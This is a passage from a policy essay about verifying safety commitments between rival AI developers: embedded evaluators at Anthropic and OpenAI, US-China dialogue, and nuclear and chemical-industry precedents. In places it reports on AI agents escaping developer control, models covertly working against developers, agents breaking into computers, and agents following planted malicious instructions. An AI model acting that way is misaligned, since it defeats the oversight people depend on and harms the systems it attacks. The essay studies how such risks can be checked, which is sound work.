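Most of those studies couldn't rule out that tolerant people seek more contact. *The Contact Hypothesis Re-evaluated* (Paluck, Green and Green, 2019) therefore covers only studies that assigned people to contact at random and measured the result at least a day later. Across the 27 that qualified, contact reduced prejudice by an average of 0.39 standard deviations. If we assume normal distributions, a person who had the contact would be less prejudiced than one who hadn't about 61 percent of the time. The effects on racial and ethnic prejudice were much weaker, and none of the studies tested them in adults over 25.

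These numbers probably don't apply well to safety engineers at rival AI companies. Many of them have worked or studied together, so there may be little prejudice to reduce. More importantly, the studies measured how people feel about a group, which is closer to liking than to trust in the sense that matters here. A visitor who spends six months at B will probably like B's testers more by the end, and may therefore report on them too favorably.

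### What would get in the way

Staff exchanges can expose trade secrets, which a visitor can't unlearn when she returns to her employer. In 2017 Waymo, the self-driving car business that began at Google, accused an engineer of taking about 14,000 files before he left and started a company that Uber bought. Uber settled the following year for shares worth about $245 million. To reduce this risk, the host usually gives the visitor a laptop, blocks downloads and logs what she opens. The log also protects the visitor, who can use it to show that she never saw a method her employer later uses. But the host could be cutting corners in any room she isn't allowed to enter.

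Security staff worry about visitors because spies target frontier models and every extra account is another way in. US export rules can also treat showing certain technology to a foreign citizen as exporting it to that person's country. The host can run its own background check and keep the visitor's account separate from the systems that hold model weights. US and Russian weapons laboratories exchanged visits in the 1990s, so the problem isn't hopeless, but vetting could take up much of a six-month stay.

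B may also offer A's tester a job, and most agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff are illegal. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call each other's employees. Adobe, Apple, Google and Intel later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by their staff. The government's settlement with the companies still allowed no-hire clauses that a genuine joint project reasonably needs, provided that the companies write them down, limit them to the people involved and give them an end date. A clause covering two named visitors for a year might qualify, though California courts have refused to enforce broad no-hire clauses. A simpler option is for A to promise its tester a bonus for returning, which requires no agreement with B.

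The visitor's own interests are harder to deal with. She probably holds shares in A, which may be worth far more than her salary and could rise if B has a scandal. She may also want to work at B one day. Outside evaluators can own no shares in the company they assess, but a visitor from A could follow that rule and still have a large stake in B's failure. B can make her disclose her holdings and keep her out of any decision that could move A's share price, and fixed questions give her less room to slant her answers. Sending visitors in both directions also helps, since each company knows the other could respond to an unfair report with one of its own.

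Staff also need to know that they won't lose their jobs for talking. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the firings were justified, other employees may now say less to visitors. A written list of what hosts can discuss would protect them better than general encouragement to be open.

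Most of these difficulties exist because the visitor works for a competitor. An embedded evaluator doesn't, and so avoids many of them.

### Anthropic's evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators and described them as the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. Gyges (2026) quotes the pledge in full in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* The evaluators would examine how Anthropic trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei cited as a precedent bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

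Bank supervisors work for the state, which can order a bank to change, whereas Anthropic's first choice was a contractor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported a week later that Anthropic would pay Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also helps business customers adopt Anthropic's models, under a partnership that the companies announced in December 2025.

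That arrangement seems to conflict with the conditions evaluators were asking for. On 18 September more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), and the number later passed 200. They wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess and to take no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators should also have the same access as a company's highly privileged staff, be able to speak to employees one to one, and publish their evidence after a time-limited check for secrets. They also asked for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that would continue even if a company disliked the results.

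Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' reports, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on, one person familiar with the matter said. Anthropic said it wasn't accurate to describe all of its discussions as seeking significant control over publication. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

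On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the main terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text.

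Other evaluators get less. Anthropic has set up three tiers:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
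- In the third, where METR is, they also have employee-like access.

Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review. Starting a new evaluator with little access makes sense while both sides learn to work together, but an evaluator hoping for more may hesitate to write a harsh first report.

METR takes no payment for its assessments, though it states on its site, in *Featured Research*, that it accepts free access to models and free use of them. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but others remain. Gyges points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and that METR shares a research centre with some of the companies' staff. An accountant with ties like these might have to withdraw from an audit. On this view, everyday closeness is a reason to trust an evaluator less, although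 Petropoulos hoped it would make rivals trust each other.

Gyges also objects that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. He was writing a month before the terms came out, and METR's right to publish without a veto answers part of his objection. Anthropic can still end the arrangement at any time, but it would have to do so publicly, and its rivals could judge the decision for themselves.

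### OpenAI's evaluators

Altman promised employee-like access on the same day as Amodei, and on 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. Zvi quotes the terms at length:

- *Apollo Research* will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice. Apollo will publish two reports.
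- *METR* will look for bad behaviour that OpenAI may have missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run METR sets its own priorities. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, was still under discussion.
- *Transluce* will spend six weeks on the quality of the tests that OpenAI runs after training. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A follow-up of about eight weeks, planned for early 2027, would include how test results affect release decisions.
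- *Goodfire*, which studies what happens inside AI models, will monitor training runs and help fix problems. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

The evaluators can see source code, unfinished models and training data. However, Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan evadir controles* (2026). It can speak only to employees OpenAI has selected. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so just because a finding is unfavourable.

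One of Apollo's rules covers what people say in conversation, which also matters in staff exchanges. Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. So if an OpenAI tester mentions over lunch that her team skipped a test, Apollo can follow up on the claim but can't yet publish it. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also lets OpenAI delay the release of an awkward fact. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

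Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised the agreements because OpenAI approves many of the evaluators' team members and sets different terms for each organisation. Zvi was glad that OpenAI had signed the agreements without being forced to, and thought the four organisations were good choices. But he concluded that the evaluators had far less access than an employee. They can't read the company's internal chat, for example, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, said he had seen evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

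METR has a broader remit at Anthropic than at OpenAI. It can write about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, while its first assessment at OpenAI covers one training run, which OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote was less than METR had proposed. Anthropic can't use this assessment to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promises, but the work is still valuable, because an unexpected behaviour in OpenAI's largest run could matter more than anything METR reads in Anthropic's files.

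### Were the companies answering each other or the public?

Altman's same-day reply to Amodei looks like reciprocity, in which one company opens up and its rival does the same in return. It could also be a response to the public, which had been reading all summer about AI agents that broke into other people's computers. Both companies had reason to want good news. Within days, Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also supported outside evaluators.

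The November terms slightly favour the second explanation, that OpenAI wanted to reassure the public rather than its rivals. To reassure rivals, a company would start with what they most need to know, which is whether it keeps its safety commitments. Well-known names and an impressive number of agreements could do more to reassure the public. OpenAI signed up four respected organisations but left the commitments out. It also connected the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, in which companies promised to bring in outside auditors or evaluators. In the passages that Zvi quotes, OpenAI didn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger pledge.

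ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, citing 80 incidents that the state said showed a loss of control. The lawsuit can't have prompted the four agreements, because they would have taken longer than a few days to negotiate. Anthropic had also cited the accord in October, alongside its own pledge, and it apparently relaxed its position on publication after the evaluators' open letter. Public pressure therefore seems to have shaped both companies' terms, and Anthropic's pledge may have determined when OpenAI made its own.

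The motive matters because it affects how long the access will last. A company that grants access because of news coverage may stop when the coverage fades, while one that is reciprocating has a reason to continue for as long as its rival does. If Apollo's four months began in November, they will end in March 2027. It would be encouraging if OpenAI then extended and widened the work, particularly in a month with little news coverage. Anthropic will also have to choose whether to cut METR's access to match what OpenAI allows or keep its own terms and hope that OpenAI catches up.

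### One evaluator for several rivals

The main benefit to developer A of having evaluators embedded at developer B may be that the same evaluators could also work at A. They would know what good practice looks like at both developers, and A could rely on their judgement of B without seeing any of B's internal information.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have each let an outside evaluator, METR, test internal models and read evidence that wasn't public. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR used this access to assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies might escape their developers' control. It published the results in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which confidential evidence could appear in the public report but had no control over METR's conclusions. METR stated that it had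 left out nothing else important to those conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

That statement lets other developers receive an assurance without seeing the secrets behind it. A reader at Anthropic can't see what Google showed METR, but can see that METR looked at it and doesn't think the missing parts would change a reader's understanding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report, follows a similar method. METR read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and tried to mark each place where confidential evidence influenced its conclusions.

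The more companies an evaluator serves, though, the more careful each of them becomes. Anthropic keeps the architecture of its models from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The METR team there works apart from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who deal with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. The Indian Express reports that negotiators have also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. These measures protect secrets, but they make it hard for any one person to compare two companies. If two METR teams each judge a different company's testing "adequate" but can't talk to each other, nobody knows whether they mean the same thing. The teams could avoid this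 problem by agreeing on the questions and the scale before either starts.

A shared evaluator is also an attractive target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole an access key for public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An organisation of its size can't easily match the defences of the companies it visits, so it's safer for evaluators to read the most valuable material on the developer's own machines and take away only their conclusions.

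A clean report should reassure A more if the evaluator was more likely to catch a breach. Suppose A's trust in B is 0.6, below the threshold of 2/3 in the first example, and the evaluator never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator would catch 80 percent of breaches, a clean report raises A's trust to 0.88. If it can look at only a small part of B's work and would catch 10 percent, A's trust rises to just 0.63, and A still does better by cutting corners. The evaluator must catch at least one breach in four for a clean report to bring A's trust up to the threshold.

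Nobody yet knows that figure for any real evaluator. In the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood had six days on site over three visits and delegated much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She is surely right about that question, but it is much easier to check whether B ran the tests it had promised to run. An evaluator with a desk at B and permission to read the test logs could do that now.

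## Including developers from rival countries

The third step of Amodei's September plan, coordination with authoritarian governments, would require American and Chinese developers to learn something about each other's safety work. They have far less contact with each other than the American companies have among themselves, and no outside evaluator is known to work inside both an American and a Chinese frontier developer.

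### Why contact between American and Chinese developers is harder

Export controls limit what American companies may sell to or share with Chinese ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced AI chip that China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Commerce Department had tightened the rules that week, including for Chinese organisations that rent computing power abroad. The controls also cover some technical knowledge. Zhipu, which signed the Seoul commitments, has been on a US trade blacklist since January 2025, so an American company generally needs a licence to share controlled technology with it. The rules exempt published research, so scientists can discuss a paper freely, but they may need legal advice before discussing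 an unpublished method.

China has its own restrictions. It widened its counter-espionage law in 2023 and its state secrets law in 2024, and an engineer may not know whether a model's weaknesses count as a secret. On 30 November the US government warned companies that China might stop some managers and employees from entering or leaving the country, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). These conditions make even a two-day meeting hard to arrange, and a six-month staff exchange much harder.

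Both sides also fear spies. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. More recently, the US Treasury sanctioned Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry says the sanctions have no factual basis, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Chinese developers also have reason for suspicion, because the best-documented use of the Frontier Model Forum's warning channel is to stop them from copying American models.

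No regulator has authority over both American and Chinese developers, so nobody can inspect both OpenAI and DeepSeek. A developer that suspects an American rival of breaking a safety law can complain to a state attorney general, but there is no equivalent authority covering both countries. This is unlikely to change soon. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Donald Trump told leaders of Pacific countries that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Xi Jinping had called in July for open cooperation, but he wants China to have more say in the rules.

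These obstacles lower trust and lengthen the time it takes to detect a broken understanding, which makes breaking one more tempting. An American developer hears about other American developers from former colleagues and shared evaluators, but it has few such sources in China.

One advantage of including Chinese developers is that many of them publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and test the models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models this way in 2025. It found that agents built on the most secure one were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. Chinese developers can't easily test OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models, because both companies keep those models' weights secret and don't offer their services in China.

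### Which Chinese developers take part in what

The Frontier Model Forum has no Chinese members. Three Chinese developers (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) signed the Seoul commitments, but by late 2025 none had published the safety framework it had promised. China was represented at Dumfries House, but the palace didn't say who represented it. Elon Musk wanted three or four Chinese developers to join his mutual testing scheme, but none is known to have accepted.

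In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a set of safety commitments drawn up by a think tank under China's industry ministry. The signatories included DeepSeek and Alibaba, neither of which had signed in Seoul. The companies promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and to attack their own models to find weaknesses. Developers in China and the United States can compare these promises with similar American ones, but DeepSeek answers to a Chinese body for its promises, and an American rival has no way to ask about them.

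University researchers in rival countries have more contact with each other than companies do. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) report in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American authors of AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since. Most American safety papers still have no foreign author.

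### Research topics that give little away

Some of this contact has helped China build better AI. Microsoft opened a research institute in Beijing in 1998, and its first director later founded the Chinese AI developer 01.AI. In 2015 a team at the institute invented residual networks, a way of connecting layers that made much deeper neural networks practical. The whole field benefited from that work, but a government that wants to stay ahead of China might see the institute's history as a warning against such contact.

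Bucknall and colleagues therefore ask which kinds of safety research two rival countries could do together at the lowest risk. They consider whether a joint project might

- make the most advanced AI systems anywhere more capable;
- help the rival catch up or pull ahead;
- reveal other sensitive information, such as how a country protects its power grid;
- give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a way in to shared software.

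They apply these tests to four areas of research.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Verification** | Confirming how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security; a partner may hide a flaw that lets it cheat | Well suited |
| **Protocols** | A common definition of an AI incident; standards for safety frameworks | Few technical ones; countries may push standards that favour their own companies | Well suited |
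| **Infrastructure** | Shared computers or testing software | A partner may use it to build stronger models or tamper with it | Harder |
| **Evaluations** | Tests for dangerous abilities | Some test methods improve a model's performance; tests for hacking or weapons may reveal secrets | Harder |

Verification suits cooperation between rival countries because it checks a claim that a developer has already made, which limits what the inspector learns. Asking "Did you train this model on this data set?" reveals less than asking "What did you train it on?" Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. They suggest developing verification tools in public and paying people who find flaws, so that neither country can easily plant a flaw.

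Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know. Joint evaluations are riskier because testers try to get the best possible performance out of a model, and developers can use the same techniques to improve their products. For example, asking a model to "think step by step" greatly improved performance on many tasks and is now part of how some models work. A joint test for false or biased answers would be safer than one for hacking ability.

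These verdicts compare risks but not benefits, and they rest on argument rather than a count of leaks from past projects. Bucknall and colleagues don't advise against working on the harder topics. But the two topics they favour have drawbacks as ways to build trust. Methods for verifying computing power are at an early stage, and a protocol shows what a company has agreed to write down but doesn't show whether the company follows it. OpenAI and Anthropic learned the most about each other by testing each other's models, which falls into the riskier half of the table.

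Rivals can sometimes share safety methods without a joint project. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Similarly, an American developer could publish a method for stopping AI agents from escaping a test environment, since an agent that escaped from a Chinese developer could attack American computers too.

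### Advice for people who organise dialogues

Diplomats call talks between people who don't officially represent their governments "track II". In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) collected advice on organising such talks about AI, drawing on past events, research on track II diplomacy and their own experience. Nobody has tested the advice in an experiment, but most of it is sensible.

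Recommendations for meetings between developers from two rival countries include having participants work on a shared technical problem instead of negotiating, and using funding sources that neither country could call partisan. Participants from other countries can make a meeting feel less like a contest between the two. Singapore and Switzerland are good locations because they get on fairly well with both governments. Translators help, and so does a glossary of safety terms, which the participants could write together as a first task. If the whole group gets stuck, the organisers can split it into smaller ones.

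Confidentiality matters more when developers come from rival countries than when they all work for American companies, because a careless quotation could end someone's career. Guest and colleagues advise against revealing who said what, and say organisers might name only some attendees. They also recommend publishing a summary if participants agree. Without one, developers in each country may skip safety measures because they wrongly assume that nobody in the other country would take them.

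Organisers should also make sure participants know how little influence some of the others have. Suppose a scientist at a Chinese developer argues for longer testing, and three months later her employer rushes out a model. An American who thought she could prevent this will feel deceived, but one who knew she couldn't may keep talking to her.

Talks can also do harm by spreading methods for building stronger models, making powerful AI sound more exciting than dangerous, or making participants look disloyal at home. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest prohibiting the sharing of technical details and focusing on accidents rather than military uses, which people tend to see as a contest. However, the two governments have found it easiest to agree on military uses.

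Chinese participants usually have closer ties to their government than American participants do to theirs, which may limit what they can say. But those ties can also make their public statements more informative. If a well-connected scientist in Beijing signs a public warning about AI, her government probably didn't object.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial talks are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which bring together senior scientists from China, North America and Europe. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the first meeting at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023 with two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. Participants have usually signed a statement at the end of a meeting.

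In Beijing in March 2024, they called for red lines that no AI system should cross:

- copying or improving itself without human approval;
- seeking to increase its own power and influence without approval;
- helping people design weapons of mass destruction;
- carrying out cyberattacks that cause serious harm on its own;
- misleading its developers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

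In Venice that September, participants asked countries to treat AI safety as a global public good, to prepare together for emergencies and to pay for research on verification. At a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, they warned about AI systems that deceive people and asked developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them.

The statements show that some Chinese experts worry about losing control of AI. They are weaker evidence about developers, because most signatories work at universities and can't delay a product. Bengio and staff of the Safe AI Forum, the non-profit that organises the dialogues, also helped write the 2025 paper on research topics. They know the subject well, but they have an interest in finding that cooperation can be safe.

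There seems to be no public evidence that unofficial dialogue has changed what any frontier developer does. Some developers made safety commitments around the time of the meetings. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments two months after the Beijing meeting, but so did fifteen companies from other countries, at the request of two governments. MiniMax and 01.AI joined later. In the same month as the Shanghai meeting, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with its own red lines, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. This is probably the best candidate for a change influenced by dialogue, since the laboratory builds models. But American companies had published similar frameworks long before, and the laboratory could have copied them.

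Better evidence would be a specific change that a company made soon after its staff attended the talks, that its competitors didn't make, and that someone inside the company attributed to the talks. Such evidence is hard to find because the meetings are confidential. Without it, nobody yet knows whether the talks have had any effect.

### The official dialogue since September 2026

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

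The current dialogue between China and the United States began during trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said on 24 September 2026 that the two sides had held their first talks on AI during a round of economic consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent led the American side and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. The White House announced the dialogue on 25 September, after Trump and Xi met in Washington.

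*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly the same except that the Americans call the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese call it AI. Both governments describe a forum for discussing risks and benefits and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, and both promise another meeting by the end of November.

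On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026), which may be the most useful part of their dialogue for developers. A Chinese social media account with links to the state broadcaster had listed three tasks for November: agreeing on what counts as a major risk, deciding which incidents to report and how quickly, and bringing AI into wider exchanges with more countries involved (Wallstreetcn, *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

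In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that before the channel can work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

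Suppose an American developer's agent breaks into a Chinese company's network. The developer takes two weeks to notice, a day to tell the US government and three days to persuade officials that the incident is serious. If it then takes one more day for the officials to call their Chinese counterparts and for them to warn the company, a faster hotline between the governments would save at most that day. OpenAI missed signs of trouble for weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so noticing may often be the slowest step. By 17 November neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

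Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes, and not to let AI take major military action by itself. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, saying Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

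UDN reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was scheduled for 27 November. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, so it isn't clear whether the officials met or what they agreed. Relations got worse that week. The United States announced plans for new tariffs and warned companies about doing business in China, and China restricted exports of some advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The two countries' trade truce expires in January, and Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

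Placing the dialogue within the trade talks puts powerful leaders who meet often in charge of it, but a quarrel over tariffs or rare earths could then stop it. Similarly, in July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the modest results from September may be close to the most that relations currently allow.

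### Three precedents from nuclear weapons

In July 1957, twenty-two scientists from ten countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein had called for such a meeting two years earlier, and the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for it. It became the first of the regular Pugwash conferences. Participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments, though the Soviet participants had closer official ties.

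In 1962 American and Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences proposed putting sealed automatic earthquake detectors in each other's countries to reveal secret underground tests. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea that December. But the governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the detectors, and the treaty they signed in 1963 left underground tests legal. The conferences may have had more influence on missile defence. At a meeting in India in 1964, two Americans argued that missile defences would speed up the arms race. Many Soviet scientists found this argument strange, but some came to agree over the following years, and in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that limited such defences. Historians give Pugwash part of the credit, but its share is impossible to measure because officials were also discussing missile defence.

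Pugwash was possible because many participants had helped build nuclear weapons or advised those who controlled them. Stalin's death in 1953 had also made it safer for Soviet scientists to meet foreigners.

*The Joint Verification Experiment.* In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate still hadn't ratified it by the late 1980s, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to measure an explosion. Soviet experts preferred to record the tremors from far away. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was.

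The United States and the Soviet Union then tried both methods at real nuclear tests in 1988. Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did so at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The governments then wrote both methods into new rules for checking compliance, which they signed in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

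The experiment was possible because Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to accept foreign inspectors, and unofficial contact had helped prepare for it. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, had arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put earthquake detectors near the test site in Kazakhstan. This is better evidence that unofficial contact can work than most meetings provide, because the scientists did something that many officials had thought the Soviet government would never allow.

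After the Soviet Union collapsed, its weapons laboratories could hardly pay their staff, and the American and Russian governments worried that someone might steal or sell nuclear material. In February 1992 the directors of the two countries' main weapons laboratories visited each other's sites. Some of their scientists already knew each other from the 1988 experiment. The laboratory-to-laboratory programme began with basic physics, such as joint experiments on very strong magnetic fields, and in 1994 moved on to protecting uranium and plutonium.

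American laboratories signed contracts directly with Russian institutes to install fences, radiation detectors and systems for tracking material. The first year cost only about $2 million. The work started within months, while the governments had spent two years mostly negotiating under a parallel programme. It grew into a much larger effort that improved security at dozens of Russian sites, although nobody knows how many thefts it prevented.

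The programme faded as relations between the governments worsened, despite two decades of friendship between the scientists. Russia's security services restricted visits, and Russian officials came to resent being treated as recipients of aid. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the US Energy Department stopped most contacts between the laboratories, and that December Russia told the Americans it would end most of the joint security work.

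A similar programme between American and Chinese weapons laboratories began in the mid-1990s and ended after a congressional committee accused China in 1999 of stealing American nuclear secrets. This is the closest precedent for today's AI developers, and it suggests that a spying scandal could end cooperation even if the joint work had leaked nothing.

### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

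The weapons laboratories worked for governments, which could order them to admit foreign scientists. AI developers are mostly private companies that compete for customers. The Americans didn't lose any sales when a Soviet physicist measured a nuclear explosion in Nevada, but OpenAI might lose some if an engineer from Alibaba learned how it tests its models.

The scientists of 1988 also had a fixed limit to check, 150 kilotons. They could disagree about whether an explosion had reached it, but they agreed on the unit. AI developers have no similar unit for safety, and the two countries have no treaty that limits AI models. Computing power comes closest because it can be measured, but a developer can use the same amount carefully or recklessly.

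Money mattered in Russia because the laboratories there needed American contracts to keep their staff. DeepSeek and Alibaba don't need American help to pay theirs. Chinese developers want better chips, but the US government is unlikely to offer them in exchange for access to safety tests.

AI also moves faster than Cold War diplomacy did. Six years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the test ban treaty, and eight between the talk in India and the treaty on missile defence. Frontier developers replace their best models several times a year, so any agreement about a particular model would be out of date before diplomats finished negotiating it.

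The 1988 experiment may still be the best to copy, because it was small, took place once in each country and answered a question that had held up an agreement. For AI, each government could ask one of its developers to train a small model with an agreed amount of computing power and let experts from the other country try to confirm that amount without seeing the code. Neither developer would have to reveal its best work, and a method that failed would do little harm.

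## Checking whether promises are kept

The scientists of 1988 were checking a treaty with the backing of two governments, but companies that promise each other to be careful usually have to arrange the checking themselves. Two American industries did so after disasters, with very different results. Chemical makers adopted a programme called Responsible Care, which doesn't seem to have reduced their pollution. Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which most people who have studied it credit with making reactors safer.

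### Responsible Care

In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies worried that the public would blame all of them, and in 1988 their trade association adopted Responsible Care, a program that required members to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and planning for emergencies. Members reported on their own progress. Until the early 2000s the association didn't require an outside audit, and it isn't known to have expelled anyone for ignoring the codes.

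Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government records of toxic releases between 1987 and 1996 from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business. Companies with worse records were more likely to join. King and Lenox found no sign that joining made companies improve faster, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members.

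Companies chose whether to join, so members might have been slower to cut pollution for some other reason. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of joining from other differences between members and non-members. They followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Plants whose owners took part released 15.9 percent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners didn't. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so that gap is equivalent to being three to four years behind.

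But the same two economists found in a companion study that Responsible Care made accidents at members' plants about 69 percent less likely. This may be because an explosion injures a company's own workers, stops production and makes the news, while a slow leak mostly harms neighbours who may never notice. If so, AI developers that regulate themselves might get better at preventing escapes by AI agents, which make headlines, without doing any more of the testing that outsiders can't see.

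### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

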